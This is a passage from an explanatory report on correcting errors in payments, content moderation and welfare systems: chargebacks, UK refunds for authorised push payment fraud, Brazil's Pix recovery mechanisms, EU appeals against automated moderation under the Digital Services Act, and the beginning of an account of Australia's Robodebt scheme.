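These figures leave out the harm to customers. A bank that fears a penalty can close the account of anyone who attracts repeated alerts, including people who just have an unusual job or relatives in a country considered high-risk. FinCEN encourages banks to consider closer monitoring or account limits before closing an account. Mistakes are hard to correct because a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. On September 2, 2026, US regulators confirmed that a bank may still discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from,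 and tell a customer that a closure may relate to suspected fraud. These conversations can show an innocent customer what she needs to explain, but the statement doesn't require the bank to have them or to reopen her account.

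## Reversing card payments and compensating victims of instant-transfer fraud

A bank can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but a fraudulent payment is harder to undo because someone else now has the money. Card networks have a standard procedure for taking the money back. Instant bank transfers were introduced without one, so the UK makes payment firms compensate the victim, while Brazil tries to block the money as it moves from account to account.

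### How a chargeback works

A cardholder who finds a fraudulent €400 phone purchase on her statement after five weeks still has time to dispute it. Visa and Mastercard generally give her bank 120 days from the payment to file a fraud chargeback. The bank cancels the card, refunds her and sends a claim through the card network with a code giving the reason. The network takes the €400 from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop and usually adds a fee.

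The shop can accept the loss, or contest it within a few weeks by sending evidence such as a delivery record or messages from the buyer. Her bank reviews the evidence and either drops the claim or pursues it. If the two banks disagree, they can ask the network to decide. The loser pays a fee that can exceed the price of the phone, so a small dispute is rarely worth taking that far.

The procedure works because a shop can't easily disappear with the money. It usually receives the funds a day or more after the sale, and its contract lets its bank deduct disputed payments from later sales. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss, so the bank has a reason to vet new shops and hold back part of the takings of risky ones.

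When a thief uses stolen card details online, the shop normally bears the loss. If the cardholder's bank confirmed the buyer's identity, for example through its app, the bank normally bears it instead. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, card fraud cost £594.9 million in 2025, an average of £158 per case, and banks refund the customer in almost all cases.

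A dishonest buyer can use the same procedure, keeping the phone she ordered and telling her bank that she never bought it. Shops call this friendly fraud and struggle to tell it from honest mistakes, such as a parent not recognising a child's purchase. It also leaves the bank with a genuine purchase labelled as fraud. Since April 2023, Visa has let shops defeat some of these claims by pointing to two earlier purchases, at least 120 days old, that the cardholder never disputed and that match on details such as the device or delivery address. Shops can't use this rule against a first-time buyer.

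### Why an instant transfer is hard to take back

Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, moves money between banks almost immediately, and the payment is then final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't take it. This is useful to thieves as well as to honest sellers, such as someone who is selling a car to a stranger and wants to be sure of the money before handing over the keys.

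In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money herself. Suppose a caller claims to work for her bank's fraud department and warns her that her savings are in danger. She sends £10,000 to a "safe account" that belongs to a money mule, a person who lets criminals use their account. Within minutes, £6,000 goes on to a second mule and £4,000 to a crypto exchange. When she phones her bank the next morning, the first mule's account is empty.

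When a victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud approves a payment on her own phone, her bank's software has little sign of fraud to detect. The law that makes banks refund unauthorised payments doesn't cover her, because she authorised the payment. The sums are also much larger than in card fraud. UK Finance counted 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025, with an average loss of about £2,300.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

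From 2019, many large British banks refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members returned 68% of the money their customers lost. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for firms that offer Faster Payments accounts. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, the system for very large transfers.

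The victim's firm must tell the receiving firm about a claim within two hours and repay the victim within five business days, or 35 if it needs more information. The receiving firm then pays half the cost. The required repayment is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the victim's firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. In the example, the victim gets at least £9,900, and her bank and the first mule's bank each pay £4,950.

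A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, meaning that she ignored a clear warning, failed to report the scam promptly, didn't answer reasonable questions, or wouldn't let the police have the details. Customers must claim within 13 months of the last fraudulent payment. Firms can't apply the gross negligence exception or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability made it materially harder for her to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about goods.

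The rule compensates victims but doesn't reverse the payments. The two banks pay the £9,900 out of their own funds, and the criminals keep whatever has already left the mule's account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of the rule's first year commissioned by the regulator, found that victims' firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. They recovered at least some of the money in 28% of cases. Large banks that had belonged to the voluntary code recovered 19% of the value and small firms 5% to 6%, possibly because the large banks already had faster procedures for contacting each other. Nobody collected comparable figures before October 2024, so it isn't clear whether recovery has improved.

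The 50:50 split gives the mule's bank a financial reason to act. Before the rule, a firm that let criminals open accounts generally paid nothing towards refunding the people who sent money to those accounts. Since 2023, payment firms have checked new customers more strictly, monitored incoming payments more closely and frozen more suspicious funds.

The 13-month limit may be a serious gap. Refundee, a company that pursues claims for victims, examined 594 investment scams and found that victims took about 18 months on average to report them. Refundee earns money from such claims, and its clients may not be typical. The limit runs from the last payment, which helps victims who kept paying. But someone who made one large payment into a fake fund could easily run out of time before realising the fund didn't exist. Frontier Economics had only 12 months of data after the rule began, too little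 to show how many people the limit will exclude.

### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier obtained monthly figures from 23 payment firms and held 25 interviews with firms, consumer groups and others. It estimated total losses by scaling up figures from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the nine months in between as a transition because firms were already preparing for the rule.

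Many victims of recent scams hadn't yet reported them when Frontier collected its data in December 2025, so for both periods it counted only scams that victims reported within six months of the payment. This is the same precaution as comparing June's seven-day card fraud figure with January's seven-day figure. In 2023, scams reported within six months accounted for 80% of the losses that victims eventually reported.

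Losses also rise every summer, so Frontier allowed for the season with a regression:

*Yₜ* = *α* + *β*₁*Tₜ* + *β*₂*Pₜ* + summer terms + error.

Here *Yₜ* is the total lost in month *t*. *Tₜ* is 1 during the transition and 0 otherwise, and *Pₜ* is 1 once the rule is in force. The summer terms give June, July, August and September their own levels. The main result is *β*₂, the average change in monthly losses from their 2023 level after the rule took effect. It was −£6.1 million, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Starting the transition three months earlier or later gave monthly falls of between £5.5 million and £7 million. Losses per £1 million transferred also fell, from £181 to £116, so the drop wasn't only due to people sending less money.

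The number of fraudulent payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but in June 2025 it reached 44,600, higher than the 2023 peak. Purchase scams involving small sums accounted for much of the increase. Some firms reported that criminals had begun asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which was more likely to trigger a fraud alert.

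The regression measures a change over time, which may not be due to the rule alone. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. A law that let banks hold suspicious payments for longer came into force on October 30, 2024, three weeks after the rule, and more firms had begun checking that the recipient's name matched the account. But fraud might have grown without the rule, as more people paid online and criminals made more use of AI, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year.

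Frontier's best evidence that the rule mattered is a comparison between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't improve at all. This is consistent with firms responding to the cost of refunds, because the worst firms had the most to pay. But some of the worst firms had probably just had a bad 2023 and would have improved anyway, so the comparison overstates the rule's effect.

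The interviews partly offset that weakness. One firm outside the voluntary code described the rule as "the main driver behind the investment" in new fraud models and a system for holding risky payments. Banks that already refunded their customers said the rule had mostly sped up existing plans. The rule therefore probably reduced fraud, but its effect could be well above or below the £73 million fall in losses.

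### What the rule cost and where the fraud went

Firms paid out about as much in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Whether the benefits exceed those costs depends on two further amounts that are much less certain:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
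| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Fall in scams reported late, if they followed the same trend | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both** | **−4 to 8** |

The international figure matters because the rule doesn't cover payments abroad. Consumers' losses on these payments were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Most of Frontier's interviewees thought criminals had moved at least some of their activity to payments outside the rule. Scam payments to crypto exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before the regulator settled the details of the rule. Frontier expects the rule to have an overall benefit because fraud would probably have grown without it. That is plausible, but Frontier's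 figures are also compatible with a small overall loss.

The Payment Systems Regulator sees no evidence that guaranteed refunds have made customers reckless, as some critics had predicted. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness, but this is weak evidence because firms told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt the prediction is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the policy, so it can't have made many people careless. That could change as more people hear of it.

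### Why the regulator says 88%

Frontier found that the share of losses refunded to victims rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a much higher share on its public dashboard, 88% (£316 million) over the 18 months to March 2026.

The two figures divide the refunds by different totals. Frontier divides them by all confirmed scam losses, including most losses the rule doesn't cover. The regulator divides them by the value of claims that firms themselves judged reimbursable. Victims made about 438,300 claims over the 18 months, and firms judged about 301,500 reimbursable, so the regulator's percentage excludes nearly a third of claims. The two figures are compatible. If £74 of every £100 lost is reimbursable and firms repay 88% of that, victims get back £65.

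The 88% would be higher if the regulator could exclude all the money that firms don't have to repay, such as the £100 excess, amounts above £85,000, and ineligible payments within otherwise valid claims. The figure helps check whether firms pay the claims they accept. It can't show whether they reject the right ones, because the calculation leaves out valid claims that firms wrongly rejected.

Firms apply the rule very differently. They refunded between 21% and 94% of confirmed losses, although some of that variation comes from poor record-keeping. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims because of customer carelessness, while others never used that exception. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of customers as vulnerable. The regulator plans to consult before the end of 2026 on how to make firms more consistent.

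UK Finance's data don't show the improvement from 54% to 65% that Frontier's do. UK Finance's figures imply that personal customers got back 68% of their losses in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. These figures include payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, and the two sources may cover different firms. Investment scams have also become a larger share of losses, and their victims got back only 48% in 2025.

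### Why UK Finance says losses rose

Less than three weeks before Frontier's evaluation appeared, UK Finance reported that APP losses had risen by 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. The findings conflict mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the victim's payment provider closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim makes the payment. If someone paid a fake investment firm in February 2024 and her bank closed the claim in August 2025, UK Finance would count her loss in 2025 and Frontier would count it in 2024.

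Frontier tested this by sorting its own data by the date of the claim. The fall disappeared, and claims in the second half of 2025 were 20% higher than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose by 21% over the same two years, so the underlying records are largely consistent.

On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance (2026) objected that payment dates alone give "an incomplete picture of fraud" and that Frontier's method under-reports romance and investment scams, whose victims may take months or years to realise they were scammed. It also argued that refunds were not stopping fraud, and that online platforms and telecoms companies should do more, since most scams start there.

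The first objection is correct, but it doesn't explain the fall. Frontier applied the same six-month window before and after the rule, so late reports are missing from both periods. The comparison would mislead only if slow scams grew while quick ones shrank, which may have happened. Reported losses to investment scams rose from £158.1 million in 2024 to £221.5 million in 2025, and that rise accounts for more than two-thirds of the total increase. Many of these scams must have begun before October 2024, and nobody yet knows how many began later.

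Delays probably don't explain the whole disagreement. Victims of purchase scams, who pay for goods that never arrive, usually notice fairly quickly. UK Finance's figure for these scams rose by 20% in 2025, but Frontier found that their value had stayed close to its April 2023 level. UK Finance also counts business and international payments, which may explain some of the difference. A 2027 recount of scams from the rule's first year, including late reports, would show how much of the 21% fall was real.

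UK Finance represents the firms that pay the refunds, so it has an interest in sharing the cost. Still, there is some support for its argument about platforms, since 66% of cases in 2025 began online. Another 17% began by phone or text message. A bank sees the scam only when the victim is ready to pay, and by then she may have trusted the criminal for months.

### How Brazil blocks and traces the money

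Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025) describes two ways to stop stolen money from leaving the recipient's account. Both have existed since 2021.

A precautionary hold lets the recipient's bank freeze an incoming payment for up to 72 hours if it suspects fraud, without waiting for the victim to complain. The bank then has to return the money or release it. The hold gives an instant payment some of the delay that protects card payments, but only when the bank suspects fraud. Banks could at first use it only on individuals' accounts, but since September 2025 they have also been able to use it on companies' accounts.

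The other is the special return mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials, MED. It starts when the victim complains to her bank, which notifies the recipient's bank. The recipient's bank blocks whatever is left in the account and investigates. If it confirms the fraud, it returns the blocked money. This is a true reversal, unlike a British refund, but it can return only what the bank manages to block. In 2023 only about 9% of requests led to a refund. Britain's 28% isn't directly comparable, because it covers only claims that firms had already accepted as reimbursable.

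The original mechanism covered only the first account that received the money. In the earlier example, the claim would have ended at the first mule's empty account, even if the £6,000 was still in the second mule's account. Since October 2025, victims have been able to start a claim with a button in their banking app. This saves them time on the phone, but a faster claim doesn't help much if the money left the first account within minutes.

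The redesigned mechanism, MED 2.0, traces the money further. After a complaint, an algorithm maps the accounts the money may have passed through and automatically notifies their banks. Each bank blocks the amount requested and investigates its own customer. It returns the money only if it confirms that the customer took part in the fraud and an unbroken chain of payments links that customer to the victim. If the second mule spent £500 on a bicycle, an honest seller keeps the money. Banks must also stop customers with confirmed fraud from making further Pix payments, which can protect other people even if the investigation recovers nothing.

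Wider tracing means banks will temporarily block more innocent people's money, since nobody knows at first which recipients were involved in the fraud. False complaints are also a risk, as with chargebacks. In March 2026 the central bank was already consulting banks on how to make the dispute button clearer and harder to misuse.

Banco Central do Brasil introduced the redesign in stages, according to its *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026). Banks could use the new system from November 26, 2025 and had to use it from February 2, 2026, but at first it covered only the original payment. The central bank scheduled the extension to accounts that received the money afterward for May 11, 2026. In March it was still developing measures of how well the new system works. The 9% from 2023 was measured under the old design, so it is weak evidence of how much money the tracing will recover.

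## Appeals against automated content moderation in the European Union

When a platform wrongly removes a post, restoring it later doesn't recover the audience it would have had in the meantime. In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a photo in which both nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Ireland, disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for users over 18, which Meta did in March 2026. The body's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers this case and about 10,000 others.

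The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), the EU's law on online platforms, gave the photographer the same rights whether software or a person removed the photo.

### From a removed photo to a court

Article 17 of the Act requires Facebook to give the photographer a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or rule that the post broke and why, and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 24(5), Facebook must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

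The photographer can then turn to Facebook itself, an outside dispute body or a court:

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Can it force Facebook to restore the photo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Facebook | No fixed limit, but the decision must be timely | Facebook must reverse a decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, but Facebook is the judge of that |
| Out-of-court dispute body | Certified independent experts | 90 days, or up to 180 for very complex disputes | No |
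| National court | A judge | Varies by country | Yes |

Facebook's internal complaint process is free and stays open for at least six months after the decision. Facebook can use software to sort complaints but may not decide them by automated means alone.

The photographer can also choose a certified dispute body that covers the platform and the type of dispute. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but can reject its decision. Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would in effect privatise the courts.

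The photographer can sue at any stage, and only a court can force Facebook to act. But few people would pay a lawyer over one photo, so most disputes end with a decision by the platform or a recommendation it can ignore.

### The public database of reasons

In September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. They came from 367 active platforms, which reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of these decisions probably concern goods for sale rather than posts, because two of the three most common grounds are unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer-information rules.

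The entries in this database don't identify the post, so the photographer couldn't find the photo there and a researcher couldn't use them to check whether Facebook was right. They mostly contain categories, and platforms often choose vague ones. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted between March and October 2024. One catch-all category, "scope of platform service", covers everything from nudity to age and language restrictions. The platforms used it for an average of 41% of their statements in the last 100 days of that period, only slightly below the 43% when the database opened. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields. On one day TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries with moderation dates earlier than the posts' publication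 dates.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) used a language model to code one statement from each of 25 platforms and checked the model's work. Eighteen of the 25 statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and the private notice to the user may contain more than the public copy.

The database's design is partly to blame. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that one of its 17 main categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Anything a platform's terms prohibit fits this category, so a platform can accurately choose it even when a more specific one applies. Platforms can still choose to be specific. In September 2024, LinkedIn labelled a large batch of removed comments as harmful to civic discourse or elections, and Tessa and colleagues could link the removals to that year's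 European elections.

Platforms also publish their own transparency reports, which should agree with the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025, when new EU templates first applied. These are the actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms, in millions:

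| Platform | Public database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The data on automation are also contradictory. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X described almost all its decisions as manual but dated them to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The 43% automated share on the database's front page therefore depends heavily on how platforms fill in the form, and the true share may well be higher.

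### How often appeals succeed

Internal appeals correct far more decisions than out-of-court bodies do. In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

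Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, taking 65 days on average. In 72% of them, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. It could review the content in the other 2,907 cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. Many of these disputes were about posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. The centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions to remove a post.

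A default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the post, so it would have been misleading for the centre to count these decisions too and say that users won 88% of the time.

The best figures on whether platforms follow the recommendations come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, puts the body's effectiveness at nearly 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both employers have an interest in the system's success.

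These percentages count every case in which the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended. They are often higher than a pure compliance rate would be, because they include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and it had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta. TikTok's figures show that a non-binding system can work when a platform cooperates, but the duty of good faith has so far achieved little at Meta.

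### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Commission's 30% figure is the share of appeals that led to a reversal. It doesn't show that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals, or 20,000, are wrong. One in five users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, and so does one in 100 of those who broke a rule. The platform receives 4,000 justified appeals and 9,800 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, it will reverse 29% of the appealed removals, although only 2% of all its removals were wrong.

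In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly treated people who appeal and *b* the share of everyone else who does, then with perfect reviewers

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

A reversal rate of 30% is therefore consistent with many error rates. The error rate would be 30% if wrongly and rightly treated people were equally likely to appeal, about 8% if wrongly treated people were five times as likely, and about 2% if they were 20 times as likely. Meta estimates that about one in 12 of its enforcement actions is wrong, which would fit the 8% case, though the Commission's 30% also covers other platforms. The true rate could also be above 30%, for example if reviewers repeat the software's mistakes or if wrongly treated people are more likely to give up.

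In the example, 16,000 wrongly treated authors never appeal. A platform that treated every unchallenged removal as correct would count only 4,000 errors and could report 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy figures mean little without a definition. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. For the second half, under the new EU template, it reported 91.8%, according to Trujillo and colleagues. The drop is probably due more to a different way of counting than to a sudden decline in its software. To estimate its true error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of all its decisions, including uncontested ones.

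Appeals Centre Europe's 59% figure is even less representative. More than a third of the cases it reviewed came from three campaign groups, which choose the posts they dispute. It overturned 68% of the decisions those groups challenged. Platforms also affect the figure by sending the Centre some posts and not others.

On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta binding, and Meta now has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the tool for reporting illegal content will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20. If easier appeals attract more weak cases, Meta's reversal rate will fall even if its software makes as many mistakes as before.

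### What a restored post is worth

Most posts get most of their views quickly. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that the median tweet got half of its views within about 80 minutes, and that after a day about 95% of tweets were getting practically no new ones. If a platform removes such a post as soon as it appears and restores it two days later, its author may have lost nearly the whole audience. A 65-day wait for an outside decision is more than 1,000 times as long as the median tweet takes to get half of its views.

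Posts on other platforms can attract viewers for much longer, because people find old videos and pictures through search. The harm from a removal also depends on when it happens. Half of the items Pinterest acted on in late 2025 were more than 372 days old, so their authors had already had over a year to reach people. The loss is greatest when software immediately removes a post about something current, such as an invitation to a demonstration on Saturday, because an appeal that restores the post on Monday comes too late for anyone to attend.

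Restoring a post late can still be worthwhile. The Czech photographer, for example, can show the picture to future visitors. A successful appeal can also remove the "strike" that a platform records against an account for breaking a rule, and repeated strikes can lead to suspension. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but Appeals Centre Europe found that the post did not break the rule. TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike.

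Late review could help most with suspended accounts. The owner loses contacts, and perhaps income, every day the suspension lasts, so even a decision after 65 days can prevent most of the future harm. Yet Appeals Centre Europe was able to review fewer than 150 suspensions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, and they sometimes reply that they can't find it. Without that evidence, a platform can't properly review the suspension internally either. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) criticises Meta's new commitments for not solving the problem of unjustified suspensions.

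A platform could help a restored post reach some of the audience it lost by showing it to followers as if it were new, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require this. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties under the Act. A platform that follows the procedure but misjudges a photo hasn't necessarily breached any duty, so the user who posted the photo may get it back without compensation for the weeks it was down.

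### Restoring a post without correcting the software

A successful appeal corrects one decision. If Facebook's software removed the Czech photo because it misclassifies blurred nipples as bare ones, it will also remove similar photos by other photographers. Suppose it wrongly removes 1,000 such photos a month, and 50 photographers each appeal and win. Even if Meta promptly restores those 50 photos, the other 950 will stay down, and the software will wrongly remove another 1,000 the following month.

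Someone has to notice what the 50 cases have in common before the exposure window can close. Meta could then retrain the classifier (the software that sorts posts into allowed and prohibited) or raise the score at which it removes nude photos, though a higher score would miss more real violations. Meta could also search for the other 950 and restore them without waiting for complaints.

The Act's rules on appeals don't require any of this, but its rules for the largest platforms require them to reduce systemic risks and list following dispute bodies' decisions as one possible measure. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use trends in those decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. That would be useful, but the outside bodies provide little information for it. Appeals Centre Europe rules on single disputes and makes no general findings about a platform's policies.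 Its default decisions, nearly three-quarters of the total, can't help correct a classifier because nobody at the centre examined the posts.

Internal appeals provide far more cases. But if professional photographers contest every removal and teenagers never do, software retrained on those appeals will keep making the same mistakes with teenagers' posts.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms pay the dispute bodies whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for handling many disputes instead of deciding them well. They draw on their experience with a working group of platforms that the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry organisation, has run for more than a year.

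Their best evidence is the laboratory experiment that influenced the original proposal. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play a game that imitated content moderation, and found that access to an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the experiment, the complainant paid a "not negligible" fee, refunded only if they won. The platform paid the body only when the platform lost, and the decision was binding. The final Act made decisions non-binding and allowed bodies to charge users only a nominal fee, though none now does. Since users choose the body, one that charges loses business to those that don't. Hungary's dispute body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026. The experiment therefore offers little support for the current system.

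Making disputes free also raises the risk of abuse. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) warned that bad actors could take every removal to arbitration. Platforms including Google, Meta and TikTok also raised concerns about abuse, inconsistent decisions and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The Act gives platforms some protection. They can stop processing complaints from people who often file obviously unfounded ones, and a user who acts in manifestly bad faith may have to reimburse the platform's costs.

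So far, there is little sign of abuse on the scale the platforms feared. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, compared with tens of millions of internal appeals, and the platform was wrong in about half of the removals the centre could review. But the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, so costs could become a bigger problem.

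The platforms have a stronger case on scope. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the Act's rules on disputes. The limits of those rules are still uncertain. Hungary's dispute body rejected disputes about accounts suspended after hacking, and YouTube maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments. Platforms also have to protect the data they share. *Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube at first sent Appeals Centre Europe no content, saying the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since reached a data-sharing agreement.

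The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on November 13, 2026, calls the system "operational and developing" and examines problems with eligibility, fees, information exchange and the implementation of decisions. The platforms have a good argument on fees. A charge of €5 or €10, refundable to anyone who wins, would discourage people from filing disputes in bulk and cost little to someone with a strong case. But the charge would be unfair if platforms continued to withhold the disputed posts. They already pay for default decisions, which don't identify their mistakes, and they could get more informative decisions for the same money by sending the content.

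## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A photographer who wins an appeal against Facebook gets one photo back, while the software goes on removing others. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked the same way between 2015 and 2019. Many people who challenged a welfare debt won, but the government kept using the same method to bill everyone else. Over roughly the same years, the Dutch tax authority drove thousands of parents into debt by reclaiming their childcare benefits. In the Netherlands, though, the highest court sided with the authority until 2019.

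### How averaging created debts

Australian working-age benefits depend on what recipients earn each fortnight. The tax office's records show what employers paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt compared the two by spreading the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming. Australia's tax year starts in July, so both halves fall in the same year. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 (simplified, invented rates). An income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$480, so the software calculates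 an overpayment of 13 × A$480, or A$6,240, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging reliably gives the right answer only when someone earns about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

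Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income had been steady. Under the new scheme, the department wrote to recipients about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If a recipient didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from a job she had left years earlier, the department used the averaged income as the evidence against her. This moved the burden of proof to the recipient, although the department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers itself. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

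The department treated an unanswered letter as grounds for a debt, whereas a bank takes a cardholder's silence as a sign that a payment was genuine. The person who hadn't answered the department bore the cost of any mistake.

### Warnings inside the government

Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services ran the payments, and Social Services looked after the law on them. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reconstructed what each had known. These are some of the warnings and responses set out in the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023):

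| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaged debts may not be consistent with the law | Human Services removes references to averaging from its proposal |
| 2014 | In a Human Services analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differ from manual calculations | Work on the scheme speeds up |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot don't respond | Staff draft a briefing for the department's head but don't send it |
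| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice | The permanent head stops the request |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants from PwC all but finish a critical report | The department never takes delivery |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sends draft advice that undermines averaging | Social Services pays the bill and leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises against averaging | The government announces the end of the practice eight weeks later |

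The 95% figure includes small differences, so it doesn't show how large the errors were, but it came from the department's own comparison, made before the scheme began. Ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a document that promised no change to how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Royal Commission concluded that the document was likely to have misled the Cabinet members who didn't know the background. Robodebt had almost no detection delay, because some officials knew of the fault before the first wrong debt.

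### Winning one case at a time

On March 8, 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the Department of Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly salary records. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling and did not appeal, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

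More rulings followed. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging. In those 114 cases, the tribunal had not considered the legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

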